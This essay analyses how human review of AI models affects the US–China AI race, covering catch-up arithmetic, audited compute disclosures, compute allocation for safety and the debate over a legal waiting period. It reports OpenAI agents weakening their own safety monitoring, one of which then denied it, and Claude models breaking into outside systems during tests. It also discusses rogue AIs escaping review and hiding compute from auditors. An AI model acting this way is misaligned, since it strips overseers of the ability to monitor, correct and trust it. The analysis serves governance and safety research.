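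American policy on this is unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects something in between. Anthropic has sketched two scenarios for 2028, one in which tighter controls preserve the American advantage and one in which Chinese companies use loopholes to catch up.

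Parrack's third objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. If it kept its chips, it could probably recover. Suppose an American effort with nine times as many chips as China fell behind, dropped its review and needed three months to reach the level China had already reached. By the catch-up formula, it would catch up with China in about 3.6 months. With the 1.9-fold speed advantage that Parrack gives a single company, it would take a little over six months. But the Americans would first have to notice they were behind, and China might not release or announce its best model.

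### How much of the follower's speed comes from the leader

These calculations treat the challenger's speed as independent of the leader's, but a challenger that copies the leader will slow down when the leader does. Lifland and colleagues count this as a benefit of slowing American development, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms and models to steal.

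tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the current lag is therefore a poor guide, and that what matters is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from America. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to stop.

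How long a follower takes to catch up can depend on how much of its progress comes from copying the leader. Suppose the two advance at the same speed, with the leader six months ahead, and the leader then halves its speed. If the follower continues at full speed, it catches up in a year. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, and that half slows along with the leader, the follower advances at three-quarters of its old speed and needs two years.

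Nobody knows how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from copying American models. The roughly constant gap between Chinese and American models is consistent with heavy copying, but it would also appear if Chinese companies were improving as fast on their own. The leader could help distinguish these explanations by slowing down, at some risk to itself. A waiting period that covers only internal research would help less, because the newest models would stay on sale and could still be copied.

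### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, the leader slows down and still wins. The leader, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of China in mid-2026. China then steals one of its models and narrows the gap to two months, but a shortage of chips keeps China from catching up.

OpenBrain later finds evidence that its most advanced AI is working against it. In the slowdown ending, it stops using that system and returns to weaker ones whose reasoning people can read. The American government transfers most of the computing power of rival American companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The extra computing power makes up for the delay, and OpenBrain builds a trustworthy successor before China can overtake it.

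By the k^0.8 formula, 2.5 times as many chips offset a slowdown of about 2.1-fold. The transfer could therefore offset a 60-day wait if software would otherwise double every 30 days, but not a 4-fold or 6-fold slowdown.

The ending assumes that the government can take over its companies' chips within weeks, that OpenBrain notices the problem in time, and that a few months of careful work are enough to solve it. It also assumes that China can't quickly get more chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the last assumption for 2027 and 2028. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, makes worse chips than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC and has lower yields, and only the Dutch company ASML has built the lithography machines that the best chips require. But the Project calls American enforcement of the sanctions mediocre and expects China to rely partly on smuggling.

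The forecast of a six-month lag has held up well, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is about that far behind on Epoch's index. Nothing really comparable to the transfer of chips has happened so far, and without it OpenBrain's caution would have cut into a two-month lead.

### How the challenger could still win

A fixed slowdown factor favors an incumbent with many chips, so the challenger's best hope is that the factor keeps rising. People may need longer to understand more capable models, and Wang expects waiting periods to lengthen for this reason. The machine work in each round also gets shorter, which raises the factor further.

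Suppose the first round takes 30 days of machine work and 10 days of review, during which all research stops. In each later round, the machine work takes half as long and the review takes 50% longer than in the round before.

| Round | Machine work | Review | Slowdown from review | Chip advantage needed to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 10 days | 1.33 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 15 days | 15 days | 2 | 2.4 times |
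| 3 | 7.5 days | 22.5 days | 4 | 5.7 times |
| 4 | 3.8 days | 34 days | 10 | 18 times |
| 5 | 1.9 days | 51 days | 28 | 64 times |

By the fourth round, a challenger with a ninth of the chips is moving faster than the incumbent, but it has already lost a lot of time. If both started level, the incumbent would finish six rounds in about 267 days and the challenger in about 343. The challenger would overtake the incumbent during the seventh round, after nearly a year. A rogue AI with 1% of the chips would need more than six years.

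It matters more here that review gets longer than that the machine work gets shorter. If review stayed at ten days, the challenger with a ninth of the chips wouldn't overtake until the 29th round, instead of the seventh. If review lengthened but the machine work could never take less than 3.8 days, the challenger would overtake in the eighth round.

A waiting period delays this reversal but may not prevent it. If the wait doubled from 60 to 120 days while the unreviewed doubling time fell from 30 days to 7.5, the slowdown would rise from 2 to about 6, and nine times the chips would no longer be quite enough.

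The challenger also has to avoid losing control of its successors through all those rounds, which is the same risk that human review is meant to prevent. A rogue AI may care about that risk as much as a company would, since a successor with different aims would be a rival. If it stopped to check each new model, it would lose part of the advantage of escaping human review.

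## Making review cheaper and binding competitors to it

A developer that wants to keep human review can arrange the work so that review delays less research, or try to get its competitors to accept the same rule.

### Shortening the delay

Careful reviews take weeks. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks. METR spent three weeks actively evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025.

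The table applies the formula for a halt, (T + R) / T, to a review of 20 business days (28 calendar days), then shows four ways to reduce the slowdown. All the numbers are illustrative calculations.

| How the developer reviews | Slowdown with 30 days of machine work per round | With 10 days | With 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research stops for 28 days | 1.9 | 3.8 | 10.3 |
| Testers do most of the review on an early checkpoint | 1.2 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
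| Small advances get a shorter review | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| The previous model carries on the research | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 2.3 to 4.4 |
| AI prepares the material that people judge | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The early-checkpoint row assumes that the machine work is one training run. Testers spend 21 days on a checkpoint taken 30% of the way through the run, then seven days on the finished model. If training takes 30 days, they finish with the checkpoint just as training ends, and the round takes 37 days instead of 58. The overlap can't last longer than the training run, so this method never saves more than T days, and with a three-day run it saves about two days.

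Early testing also misses whatever appears late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, so the finished model still needs its own check, however short. Testing an early version can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

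Scaling review to the gain in capability saves time because most updates are small. In the table, one round in five brings a large advance and gets the full 28 days, while the others get four days each, for an average of 8.8. The slowdown still rises as research gets faster. The developer is also assuming that danger grows with test scores. A new training method might make a model much more likely to deceive its users while barely changing its scores, and that model would get only the four-day review.

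If the previous model continues the research, the halt becomes a waiting period. The table assumes that software would double once per round without review, and the range covers values of λ from 0.3 to 1. The drawback is that improvements accumulate during the wait, so the next model may differ more from the last one that people understood. If the old and new models also share a fault, perhaps because the old one helped train the new one, a faulty model does the research throughout the wait.

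AI can also run the tests, read the records and draft the findings, leaving people to judge the results. The last row assumes that this cuts the review from 28 days to seven. Better models should do this preparation faster, so it could keep up with the research loop. The time people need to judge the results would not shrink in the same way, and it sets a minimum length for the review.

There are too many records for people to review without some help of this kind. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per transcript, human review would have taken nearly 400 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

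In an earlier, less successful search, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the transcripts worth scanning. The agents picked out about 141,000 but missed a set from tests that also had internet access. The company found this set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and the set contained the fourth incident. People checking a file that AI has prepared can't easily tell what is missing from it.

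A developer can combine these methods. If AI preparation reduced large reviews to seven days and small ones to one, the average would be 2.2 days, and even three-day rounds would have a slowdown of only 1.7. With α at 0.6 and β at 1, the incumbent would then need about twice the challenger's chips to keep pace, compared with more than 18 times under the full halt. (It could also suspend review in an emergency, at the price of losing its protection.)

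### Whether review finds what it should

A faster review doesn't help if it misses serious faults, and it isn't clear that today's slower reviews catch them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. They agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

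Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for a developer in a race because the reassurance of limited capability disappears as the research loop speeds up, which is also when each day of review loses the developer the most ground.

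Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had extensive internal data for its November review of the section on automated research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but this time it could challenge a specific judgment about the early-warning threshold.

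Passing a review is stronger evidence that a model is sound when the review catches more faults. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and reviewers never raise a false alarm. A model that passes has about a 1% chance of being faulty if reviewers catch nine faults in ten, and about a 7% chance if they catch three in ten. Both reviews might take 28 days and slow the incumbent equally.

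Two incidents at OpenAI also raise the question of whether reviewers can trust the records they work from. In both, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then denied having done it. The incidents happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI didn't class them among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

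OpenAI did find out, which counts in favor of its checks. But if agents can weaken the monitoring, they can also reduce what reviewers see, so the records have to come from systems that the agents can't change. Reviewers also can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

OpenAI suggested that the agents may have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that the reason is still unknown. A review that finds a fault nobody can explain has no clear stopping point. The developer must either keep waiting, with R growing every day, or go ahead without knowing what it has fixed.

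### Audited accounts of computing use

A review rule that binds every developer removes the handicap between them, because none can gain on the others by skipping review. If review doubles the length of every company's research rounds, the leader's head start also doubles in calendar time, since a follower that was two months of research behind now needs four months to do that research.

Companies will follow such a rule only if they can tell whether their competitors do. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish regular accounts of what they use their chips for, and outside auditors to check those accounts.

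In the system Dean and Larsen describe, the company logs every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip type, the hours used and who or what started the job. For research jobs, the log also includes the code, the data and which AI agent launched the job, if one did. When the company runs a model, for customers or for its own staff, the log records which model it was, how much text it processed and whether the output goes into training another model. The log usually keeps the transcript too, unless a customer has an agreement that forbids storing it.

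The company then counts all its chips in a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. AI and people share the sorting. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers, and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the accounts every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't improve capabilities. They want false statements to carry legal liability, for example by making the accounts part of a company's financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would have a strong reason to check it.

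They don't think the basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, which might rent chips that the auditor doesn't know about or label capabilities research as something else. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat.

If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a developer with a 15% compute cap could secretly use 21%. It would then advance about 1.3 times as fast as the rule allows, according to the k^0.8 formula. That advantage is real but small compared with the slowdowns from a strict cap.

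Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a waiting period also needs these accounts, even though it restricts a model and not a number of chips. An auditor has to confirm that no job inside the company runs the restricted model, which means knowing about every job and every chip. The company might also sell the new model to customers and then have it do research through an outside account, or it could use another company's newest model. Lifland holds this view with medium confidence and thinks it applies to nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off.

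A waiting period may be easier to cheat on than a cap, because a forbidden model can be useful with few chips. Using a few percent of the company's computing power, it could choose the experiments that approved models run on the rest. An error of 6% might hide most of the benefit of breaking the rule.

The accounts would also let auditors check whether both research and training have slowed. If a rule delays only training runs, better methods pile up unused, as Wang pointed out. Lifland calls this a software overhang and warns that China could steal the unused methods.

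### What the rules can't bind

All of these rules bind companies. A rogue AI wouldn't follow them, so common rules can slow it only by denying it chips. Cloud providers could refuse customers they can't identify, and a company that logs every computing job would be more likely to notice research that no person had requested.

But an audit precise enough to police companies could still miss a rogue AI. Six percent of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is about 104,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire Horinger site. A rogue AI that controlled that many chips undetected would have about an eighth of OpenAI's research computing and, by the k^0.8 formula, would advance a little over five times more slowly than OpenAI would without review. It would be a much stronger challenger than an AI that rents chips with $100 million a year. Against a rogue AI, the incumbent therefore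 still depends on having more chips and keeping its review short.

### Who gives up the chips

Safety work needs chips as well as time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra computing for safety research should be taken from serving customers or from capabilities research. In Gan's model, a company starts with 50% of its chips on capabilities research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance that people lose control along the way.

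Taking chips from customers doesn't change when future models arrive, but taking them from capabilities research delays each one. The delay gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means living longer with each dangerous model and making customers wait longer for better ones. Halving the share for capabilities research adds only 4.1 months to the 18, partly because total computing doubles every six months and partly because research speed depends on the square root of the computing used.

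The better choice for customers depends on what happens to the research chips after the company reaches its final level of capability. If customers can then use more than 63.5% of the company's computing, they benefit a lot from the company getting there early, so they lose less by giving up some chips now. Otherwise, they lose less if the chips come from capabilities research.

Gan then limits the customers' total loss to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Within that limit, a policy that takes chips only from customers, and spends more of them on safety early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Allowing cuts to capabilities research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

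This is attractive for an incumbent in a race, because the extra safety research reduces its revenue without slowing it down. However, Gan's answer reverses for a company that uses more than 64% of its chips for research. For such a company, it would be cheaper to take the chips from capabilities research, which does slow it down. In Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of spending on computing was for purposes other than serving paying customers, which is above that threshold.

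Gan takes the probabilities from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and presents them as a conditional scenario, not as estimates. The model also represents a rival only as a rule that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan's main policies cause delays of at most 5.5 months, which is still longer than the four months by which open-weight models recently trailed closed ones.

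### The dispute over a legal wait

Amodei wants governments to impose the wait because a company that slows down alone puts itself at a commercial disadvantage. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he notes that six weeks is a long time when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would apply to every company at or near the frontier, so each could accept a longer wait than Anthropic's 14-day trial without losing ground to the others.

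The wait is one of five principles in Amodei's outline. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on capabilities that run ahead of safety. Parekh explains that the evaluators are modeled on bank supervision.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, usually by keeping out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already raised a related objection to Amodei's September essay. Karpf wanted regulation but doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

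There is reason to be suspicious of a common wait, because it tends to keep competitors in their existing order, which suits whoever is ahead. Anthropic's record on legislation is also mixed. In October, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

The November plan, though, is poorly suited to keeping out competitors, because its rules would not restrict companies far behind the frontier. Amodei also writes that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". The charge of regulatory capture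 will be easier to judge once a bill specifies which companies it covers, who measures capability, and who can change the length of the wait.

The AI Futures Project objects that the plan would do too little. Its members support domestic rules, but they estimate that the legal wait would cause a delay of up to five months and a strict compute cap about a year, far less than the many years Lifland thinks safety needs. On this view, the United States would eventually have to speed up again or let China pass it, unless an agreement slowed China too.

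Amodei wants coordination with China on safety, along with strict export controls. He answers the worry about China by arguing that there are other ways to hold it back and that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz accepts this answer. China's chip shortage supports the argument for a delay of months or perhaps a year or two, but hardly for many years. So the two sides disagree mostly about how much time safety needs, which calculations about the race can't settle.

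An international agreement would face the same problem of proving compliance as a domestic one. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties. The company said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

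So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. To enforce a shared waiting period, auditors would need to see the logs of data centers in both countries.
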